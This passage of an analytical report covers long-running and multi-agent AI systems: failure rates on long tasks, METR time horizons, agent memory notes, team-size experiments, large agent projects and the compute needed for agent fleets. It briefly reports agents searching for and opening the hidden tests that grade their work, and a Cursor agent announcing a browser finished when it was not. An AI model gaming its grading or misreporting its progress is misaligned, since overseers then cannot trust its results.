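Repeated runs can be used to separate the two effects, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together if the tasks differ a lot. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task. The rate seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models in the older data and for three of the five he could test in the same way in the newer data. The apparent rise is a fragile result, because it disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that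 people had actually been timed on.

It also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer depends on the one before. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps, which were identical in both versions, all right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. In a separate set of chains, its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% when the same chains continued to step 48.

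Most of the increase in failures came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same weakness on chains of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate fell back to that of a short chain.

These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a frontier agent operating a computer. The remedy is still sensible for a long job. An operator can divide the job into pieces, check each result, and start the next piece with only the information it needs. This requires a verifier or a person who can tell whether each intermediate result is right.

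### METR's time horizons

To measure time horizons, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people ten hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

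The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and a little over two hours for GPT-5 that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about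 a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass a working month around the middle of 2027.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise them by 28 to 47%. The horizons also depend on METR's choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

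The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The 80% horizon is more relevant to an operator, and in METR's original paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains that both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could change greatly if a few of them were broken.

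### From test tasks to work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and in the main suite a program can score the result. The professionals whose times served as the human baseline had no background in the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the company's code would be faster, so using that employee's times as the baseline would make the same agent's horizon look shorter.

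In one of the new tasks in the November update, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are easier to train on work that a program can check, so a long time horizon in software may not carry over to work that depends on judgement.

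OpenAI has published results from its own research staff that are less impressive than the benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to November figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference.

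*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart are badly misleading. One extrapolation put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The gap is real, but probably smaller than those ratios suggest. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's tasks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. If one request in five is impossible as written, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

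OpenAI's figures fit a constant failure rate poorly. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a half-life of about 37 minutes and would complete less than 5% of three-hour tasks. The reported rate for tasks of about that length is 46%. Success seems to decline slowly with length and to depend heavily on the kind of work. Success rates for each type of job are therefore a better guide to what to delegate than a single time horizon.

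Epoch AI ran a stricter test using its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

### What an agent remembers

When the history of a long job no longer fits in the context window, the harness usually has the model summarise the older part and replaces it with the summary. The agent can then keep working indefinitely, but it loses whatever the summary left out. In a dispute over a refund, the summary might record that the airline refused the first request but omit the name of the employee who promised to call back, and the agent couldn't tell from the summary that the name was missing.

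Agents can also keep information outside the context window by writing notes to a file, and they can look things up again in the original emails and documents. This is one reason a persistent agent needs a persistent computer. When OpenAI announced that it would buy the cloud company Ona, it said that Codex's most valuable work increasingly took hours or days, and that agents needed environments where their tools and context stayed available.

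Hunt and colleagues tested whether a model can resume a task from a note instead of its history. In their simulation, a small model moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time and discovered while doing so that it had to use a certain setting. It then started a job that would take hours, and paused. When it resumed, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables it had moved, the next table and the setting. They ran each condition twenty times.

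With the full history, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs after 200 tables. With a note it had written for a reader who couldn't see the conversation, it succeeded in all 20 runs after 10 tables, in 15 after 50, and in only one after 200. In 17 of those 19 failures, the only error was a missing table count, which the model had not written down. When the instructions listed the four facts the note had to contain, the model succeeded in all 20 runs at every length.

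The note with the checklist also kept the prompt short. After 200 tables, resuming from the note took 639 tokens, compared with 8,308 from the history. Writing the note used more tokens than it saved if the agent resumed only once, but by these figures it would save tokens overall by the second time. However, someone has to know in advance which facts will matter. An operator can write a checklist for refunds or database jobs, but hardly for every errand a customer might think of.

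It is harder to say whether agents get better with experience. Using a model doesn't normally change its parameters, so an agent that has worked for six months has the same underlying skills as one that started today, unless the company has replaced the model. The agent can still accumulate text, such as its owner's preferences, descriptions of past mistakes, and procedures like the routines that users teach Grok Bot.

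A new agent can take over a task without any memory of earlier attempts if its brief contains what it needs. In Corvic, the system that Hunt and colleagues work on, one agent asked another to turn a scientific paper into a PDF. The second agent installed the necessary software and produced the pages, but crashed before writing its report. The first agent worked from the files left behind, corrected two faults in the paper, and gave a new agent a better brief, which named the two faults to check and the software archive that had worked.

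That is a small example from one deployment, and notes can preserve wrong conclusions as well as right ones. They can also leave out something valuable, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest: GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness preserved its reasoning as well as its notes. Much of an experienced employee's advantage over a new hire comes from knowing the workplace, and there seems to be little public evidence on how much of that knowledge an agent acquires over months.

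### Shops and other long trials

Trials that last for weeks can show problems that don't appear in an afternoon. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each run used more than 20 million tokens. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The models rarely recovered from these failures. The failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

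Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and brought back discounts within days of saying it would end them. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers mostly stopped losing money. One helpful change was a simple procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

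These models are now old, and current ones would presumably avoid most of the pricing mistakes. The procedure will probably stay relevant for longer. Like the checklist for notes, it meant that the model did not have to recall good practice week after week.

Some failures in long-running work are hard for the owner to see. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 jobs that agents had delegated in one Corvic workspace. Thirteen ended normally and three ended in errors. The system listed all 16 as done because it marked a job done whenever the worker stopped. One worker had failed on its first call to the model. Sixteen jobs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show why a persistent agent's list of completed work can be a poor record of what it achieved.

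### Waiting

A persistent agent spends much of its time waiting for a cancellation, a reply or the end of a long computation. The simplest way to wait is to poll, or check at regular intervals. If the agent runs the model for each check, every check costs money. If it also keeps every check in its history, each one costs more than the last, and the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of checks.

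Alternatively, the agent can end its turn and let an event wake it. In the system Hunt and colleagues propose, the agent writes what it is waiting for on a shared task list, the Agent Board. When an event occurs, a second agent, the Board Keeper, reads the list and wakes whichever agent was waiting for that event.

A simulation compared several methods, using a small model that waited for a job lasting between ten minutes and 24 hours. The polling agents checked the job every 15 minutes. The table shows the average number of tokens used per task.

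| Method | 10-minute wait | 1-hour wait | 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with full history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Polling with current status only | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |
| Outside watcher | 203 | 204 | 212 |

For a 24-hour wait, polling with the full history cost about 165 times as much as using the board, and about 557 times as much as polling for ten minutes. Most of the cost came from rereading old checks, since an agent that saw only the current status used less than a tenth as many tokens. For waits of up to an hour, the board had no real advantage.

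The cheapest method for all but the shortest wait was an outside watcher, an ordinary program that monitors the job and calls the agent once when it ends. It cost less than a quarter as much as the board and woke the agent sooner, after 1.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. For a restaurant table, a small script that checks for a free slot would be enough. The board is more useful when the condition is hard to program, such as whether the landlord's reply sounds like a refusal.

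A model making that decision may fail to wake an agent when it should. In a separate test with 300 simulated boards, the Board Keeper never woke the wrong agent, but it missed nine of the 250 wake-ups it should have sent, or 3.6%. A program that matched keywords missed more than half. The test was easy, with at most seven agents waiting and clear descriptions of what each was waiting for, so the Board Keeper could miss a larger share in practice.

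A missed wake-up is worse than an unnecessary one, because the agent may wait forever and its owner may assume that nothing has happened. If the misses were independent, an agent that relied on 20 such wake-ups would have about a 52% chance of missing at least one. A deadline would catch many of these misses with little extra computation. For example, an ordinary timer could wake the agent on Friday morning if it had heard nothing about the table by then.

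## Do many agents achieve more than one?

If a program can score the result, a hundred agents usually do better than one, but far less than a hundred times better. They tend to do best in several small teams. When a job must be split so that each agent has only part of the information, adding agents can make the result worse.

### Three ways to use a hundred agents

Suppose a company wants one of its programs to run faster and can spare a hundred agents for twelve hours. It can have them all work separately and keep the fastest version. It can put them in one team that shares its discoveries. Or it can set up ten separate teams of ten and keep the best team's version.

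*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 12 tasks, which included speeding up code for graphics chips, tracing groundwater pollution to its source and writing machine-checkable proofs. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that is small by current standards. Each agent had its own isolated workspace and 12 hours to work, or six hours on a task about exploiting a browser flaw. A verifier scored their submissions, and on most tasks it did so while the agents were still working.

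The teams had no manager and no assigned roles. Members posted notes and read each other's posts on a shared forum, and the software labeled each post with its author's best score so far. A team's result was the best submission by any member.

With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The table shows six of them. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better.

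| Task | One agent, average | Best of 100 agents | One team of ten, average | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Machine-checkable proofs | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Pollution source | 49.1 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 109.0 |
| Chip code (KDA Chunk Forward) | 7.27 | 11.83 | 13.12 | 16.54 |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Chip code (Kimi-Linear Decode) | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

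Teams helped most on the proofs, where a single agent rarely made progress. They added almost nothing on the advertisement task, because a few independent agents already came close to the best score any method reached. Teams did worse than independent agents on Kimi-Linear Decode, where so many attempts failed outright that the agents had little to share.

On average, the ten teams scored 27% higher than the 100 independent agents. Without the proofs, the average gain is about 12%.

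Some of the gain comes from sharing. One team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, although both groups ran for the same time.

Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores on all four dropped when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

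The forum posts suggest that this happens because agents copy whatever works. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a discovery quickly in a small team, but it can leave almost everyone in a team of 100 refining the same idea.

The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one or two runs per task at each of the two largest sizes. For these teams, the forum also listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, so members may have lost track of older findings. Ten is not always the best size. On the graph task, two teams of 50 both scored a perfect 100.

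Teams with a manager agent did worse on all three tasks for which the researchers reported results. They left out a fourth task because its scoring program often crashed. The manager assigned the work and collected the reports. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for a team without a manager. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it, because they could not communicate with each other.

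### Why several small teams win

A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attempt with the largest Z also has the highest score, so the expected best of N attempts is

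E[best of N] = μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is the expected largest value among N standard normal draws.

To find a_N, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw is at most z, and φ(z) the density of the distribution at z. All N draws are at most z with probability Φ(z)ᴺ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, N·φ(z)·Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹, and therefore

a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz.

This integral has no simple formula for general N, but a computer can evaluate it.

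| Attempts (N) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_N | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

The best of ten attempts is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and another 90 attempts add only 0.97. If teams and single agents vary equally, an operator who replaces 100 single agents with ten teams therefore gives up 0.97σ by making fewer attempts. The teams' best score is still expected to be higher if their average exceeds the single agents' by more than that. On the graph task, it was higher by 2.3 of the single agents' standard deviations. The loss from making fewer attempts shrinks as the budget grows, from 1.30σ at 20 agents to 0.73σ at 1,000. One large team makes a single attempt, so a_N is zero and its expected score is its mean.

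On the graph task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had 79.0 and 8.5. The expected results are

100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The predicted gain is 12.7%. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1, which the paper reports as a gain of 17.0%, although the rounded scores give 16.7%. The prediction was almost exact for the single agents and somewhat low for the teams. Each task had only ten or eleven team runs, so the measured best of ten teams depends almost entirely on the single best run, and a difference of three points is not surprising.

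The formula is less useful as a forecast. It correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but its estimates of the gain were sometimes far off. For the advertisement task, it predicted a 28% loss, but the teams gained 0.7%. Failed runs had inflated the single agents' standard deviation, so the formula's estimate of their best result was better than was possible. For KDA Chunk Forward, it predicted a 0.8% gain, but the teams gained 40%. The single agents' scores had clustered just below 12. A normal distribution has no such ceiling, and the teams got past it.

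Giving one agent more time helped less than adding a second agent on the graph task, the only one where Wang and colleagues tested this. One agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, which costs the same as one agent for 12, averaged 57.4. But the better of two independent six-hour agents scored 57.6, so with two agents the gain came from making a second attempt rather than from cooperation.

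Stronger models may gain less from working in teams. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led on only three of eight tasks at the full budget, and most of the others were ties. When one agent already does a task well, more agents can add little. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied little between runs, so additional attempts didn't improve its best result much. Teams of a frontier model would probably help more on harder tasks.

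### When each agent has only part of the information

Every agent in those experiments could see the whole problem. That isn't always possible, because a job may be too large for one context window or the information may be spread across accounts and departments.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by dividing data equally among 2 to 100 agents, each of which had to end up with the correct overall answer. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a partial answer from each of the others. Tasks of medium difficulty, such as computing a running total, required each agent to use its neighbours' results. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread across the team, any agent might need information from any other. The 1,620 experiments used three open-weight models and three ways of communicating: direct messages, messages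 to everyone, and shared files.

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, averaged a 36.9% success rate. Its rate was 62% on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest, where teams of 50 or more agents never succeeded. A single agent with all the data did much better, so the tasks themselves were not the main problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the data between two agents reduced the single agent's success rate by 15 to 49%. Splitting it among 50 reduced that rate by 80 to 100% on the medium and hard tasks.

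The agents communicated a lot and often organised their messages sensibly, but they mostly failed when they had to combine the information they had received. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% when nearly correct answers counted and 62% when only exact answers did.

These results probably exaggerate the difficulty for a current fleet. The models date from 2025, and the amount of data grew with the team, so larger teams had larger problems. A real team also needs only one member to deliver the right answer. But the comparison with a single agent still suggests that dividing the information is likely to do harm if the job fits into one agent's context window.

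### What coordination costs

A team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and 4,950 for a hundred. The work a team can do grows at most in proportion to the number of agents, but communication can grow with the number of pairs.

Suppose each agent in a team of n spends 1% of its time communicating with each colleague. The team then produces as much useful output as n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1)) agents working undisturbed. Output peaks at about 50 agents, who together achieve as much as 25 undisturbed agents. At 101 agents, communication takes all their time. If each colleague takes 5% of an agent's time, output peaks at about ten agents, who achieve as much as five or six undisturbed agents.

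Real teams can avoid some of this. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and most of the file activity in 1,902 runs of small programming jobs by teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. In one job, they split a specification into four parts and distributed them among the agents. Under the most basic conditions, teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. Every team succeeded in every run, so the extra messages did not raise the success rate. In the teams of eight, four agents had no part of the specification, yet they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

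Much of the growth in messages came from agents contacting each other for the first time early in the run. In a longer job with 16 consecutive steps, the average number of messages rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, but was 46.8 with 16. The largest teams had mostly switched from messaging individual colleagues to messaging everyone at once.

Shared files can also replace repeated messages. When the researchers made teams of eight agents coordinate through files, the teams used about 42% fewer output tokens on the job with the divided specification. On a job where each agent handled consecutive steps, the same rule increased output tokens by about 10%, because those agents were already passing their work along in files. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator made no reliable difference to either job.

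Some failures did not depend on how much the agents communicated. Two agents completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine of ten runs, and so did four agents. Eight agents, each handling one step, failed all ten times. They discussed rounding in every run but could not agree whether to round the tax immediately or round everything at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both the tax and the final invoice, so it did not have to negotiate the rounding with another agent. The agents organising the conference dinner could fail in the same way if the one that finds the venue records a price before tax and the one that tracks the budget assumes that tax is included.

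The success rates in this study call for some caution because the agents often searched for the hidden tests that would grade their work, and in the main runs they could open them. Destefanis and Aste repeated the key conditions with the tests out of reach. The agents still searched for them in four-fifths of the runs, but the findings about coordinators and shared files still held.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by using 1 to 32 agents to build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens rose with every increase in team size. This is weak evidence that eight is the best number, because an agent may use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do, and token counts don't measure the quality of the applications.

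### A compiler, a browser and a proof

Large projects add a difficulty that these experiments leave out, because someone has to find enough separate pieces of work for all the agents.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by writing a small file marking it as taken, then merged its finished changes into the shared code and chose another task.

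This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

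Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, he also added stricter automatic checks. The resulting compiler, about 100,000 lines long, could build a working Linux for three families of processor, though for one of them it still needed GCC for part of the start-up code. The code it produced ran slower than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team, according to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*.

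Cursor's browser project used far more agents and needed several redesigns. Lin, its engineer, explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the first teams had no hierarchy and coordinated through a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because most were waiting for the file. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

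Lin then tried a fixed plan with one agent in charge of carrying it out, but the whole system had to wait for its slowest worker. Next he had a single agent plan, supervise and review. This overloaded the agent, which sometimes stopped work or announced that the browser was finished when it wasn't. In the final design, planners divide the project and hand large parts to other planners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task.

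This version ran for a week without intervention. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at once at its peak. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN rather slowly, but it could not run JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because an agent had disabled that part while others were still building it. Fortune (2026) described the project as buggy and incomplete, and Cursor had never intended it for general use.

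Nobody steered the agents during a run, but people changed the instructions between runs. An early request to implement the official web standards led agents deep into obscure features. Another version of the instructions led to a structure that could never have become a full browser. Later instructions had to specify which outside libraries to avoid and how fast the program should be.

Lin also had to tolerate some errors. When every change had to be correct before an agent could save it, a single typo could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing small errors for a while kept the work moving, and the number of errors stayed roughly steady, but the code then needed a clean-up before release.

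Cursor's hierarchy worked, although managers hurt Wang and colleagues' teams, perhaps because the jobs were different. Wang and colleagues' agents were all improving the same solution, so each could use what the others discovered. An agent working on how a browser draws text has much less need to know what the agent working on page layout has found. Cursor also had many planners, so its agents didn't all have to wait for a single manager. At first it did send all finished work through one "integrator" agent, but The Decoder reported that this created more bottlenecks than it removed.

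In July, Cursor compared its old system for organising agents with a new one, using the same models and time limit (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, and the researchers scored the result on tests the agents had not seen. Running Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old one struggled so badly that Cursor paused it before the end of the second hour. Cursor had built new software for tracking changes, partly to expose conflicts such as two planners designing the same feature in different ways. The models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training, but this applies to both systems.

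Two later large runs were in mathematics. In September, dozens of agents and a researcher completed the first full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the task was to translate a known argument into Lean and fill in the details. According to Anthropic, the agents produced about six billion output tokens in a little under two weeks. The proof involved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and listed the statements that were ready to work on.

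Anthropic repeated the proof in November with 1,000 agents and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, but without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that this took 28.7 hours instead of 11 days. The agents used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped. All of them could claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database, so the helpers didn't depend on the lead for information.

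The ninefold speed-up cannot be credited to the number of agents, because the model was also newer and people had supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in September. The run does show that a thousand agents can finish a difficult job together when they have a good list of its parts and a program that checks each one.

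### Jobs without a verifier

All of these projects had some automatic way to recognise good work. Lean checks proofs, and a compiler can be tested by whether it builds Linux. The browser agents had official web standards, a strict compiler and reference images to compare their pages with. Without such checks, an operator with ten finished solutions still has to work out which is best.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Agents attempted each question eight separate times, and the researchers tried several ways of settling on a final answer without knowing the correct one. The table shows the share of correct answers for the small model GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and on a set of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

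| Final answer | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 27% | 25% |
| The most common of eight answers | 33% | 26% |
| The answer with the highest stated confidence | 51% | 31% |
| Chosen by an agent that can search all eight attempts | 56% | 37% |
| At least one of the eight is correct | 59% | 51% |

Voting lost most of the benefit of multiple attempts because the correct answer was often in the minority. An agent that could review the attempts and check their evidence recovered nearly all of that benefit on BrowseComp and about half on the expert questions, while adding about 6% to the cost. The agent can also combine partial answers. On difficult medical questions that require long replies, it raised the score from 8.7 to 28.0, compared with 9.9 when choosing by stated confidence. A good reviewing agent can therefore partly replace a verifier, but less reliably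 on harder questions.

Office work on a computer rarely has a verifier. OSWorld can score an expense claim because its designers wrote the task and know the correct account code. A company that uses an agent to find the code usually doesn't have the answer to check against. It can easily check some things, such as whether the amounts add up or a receipt is attached, but a claim can pass those checks and still have the wrong code.

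Repeated attempts can also cause problems when the agents act on real systems. If a hundred agents each write a program, the operator can discard 99 of the programs, but if ten agents each try to book the same dinner, the user may end up with ten reservations. The operator can have the agents prepare the work separately and let only one submit it, but this doesn't help with steps whose outcome is unknown until someone takes them, such as asking an airline for a refund.

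Many office jobs can be split among agents that don't need to communicate. A thousand invoices from unrelated suppliers, for example, are mostly a thousand separate small jobs. Output then grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, but so does the number of mistakes that someone has to find.

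## How many agents can the available computing power run, and at what cost?

The newest AI chips could probably run more than ten million agents at once, and many more if most of them are waiting. Cost is the tighter limit. At one published price for chip time, a $20 monthly subscription pays for only about twelve hours of work by an agent using a small model.

### From chips to agents

One chip can serve several agents at once, and an agent that is waiting doesn't need a chip at all. An operator can therefore estimate

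fleet size = chips × agents served per chip ÷ active share.

The team experiments by Wang and colleagues provide a value for the middle term. They ran a model with 27 billion parameters on groups of four Nvidia H200 chips, with about ten working agents per group. That is 2.5 agents per chip, so 100,000 chips would serve

100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 agents at once.

If each agent is active 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, the same chips support

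250,000 ÷ 0.05 = 5,000,000 agents.

Ten agents per group is a cautious figure. Wang and colleagues chose it so that no team would have to wait for the model, and did not look for the maximum. Their cost calculation assumes twelve per group on most tasks.

The 5% is an average, but an operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Owners in the same country tend to send requests at the same times of day. If the active share reaches 15% in the evening, 100,000 chips support only about 1.7 million agents. Random variation matters little at this scale. If five million agents became active independently of each other, the number active would almost always stay within 1,500 of 250,000. Operators can lower the evening peak by leaving some work, such as sorting the day's receipts, until night. Anthropic has lowered usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, according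 to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

### Larger models, longer histories and screenshots

A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so the 27B model needs about 54 billion operations per token. Epoch AI estimated 100 to 600 billion for GPT-5, which is two to eleven times as many. If computation is the limit, the 100,000 chips would serve between 22,000 and 135,000 agents at once with GPT-5, compared with 250,000 with the 27B model.

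Context length can matter even more. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, but one read can serve hundreds of agents. The chips must also read each agent's KV cache, a stored record of its context, separately for that agent.

Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Each agent's cached context adds about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,500 tokens, and so about 4.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the caches of 120 agents take up as much memory as the parameters. The rack's modelled output stopped rising at about 869 simultaneous requests with 8,000 tokens of input each, and at 130 with 25,000 tokens each. Beyond that point, adding agents only slows down the others.

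Epoch then corrected the model with data from 111 real test runs, which lowered the rack's estimated output by more than a third. It scaled the result up to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table show how many active agents that output could support at 35 tokens per second each, which Epoch considers roughly the slowest acceptable speed.

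| Input per request | Output of all 3.4 million chips | Active agents per chip | Fleet on 100,000 chips, 5% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 168 | 336 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | 50 | 101 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second | 4 | 8 million |

The last row is closest to Wang and colleagues' 2.5 agents per chip, though the chips and models differ. The first row greatly overestimates capacity for agents that work through a screen. Epoch treated every request as a new one with 1,000 tokens of output. A real agent mostly resends the same history, which the provider doesn't have to reprocess if it keeps the cache. But the agent may have to read a whole screenshot to produce one short click command.

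Screenshots quickly move an agent down the table because they lengthen its context. If each one takes 1,500 tokens, a round number for illustration, and the harness keeps them all, the twenty-round restaurant booking ends with a context of 30,000 tokens, and a 100-round office job ends with 150,000.

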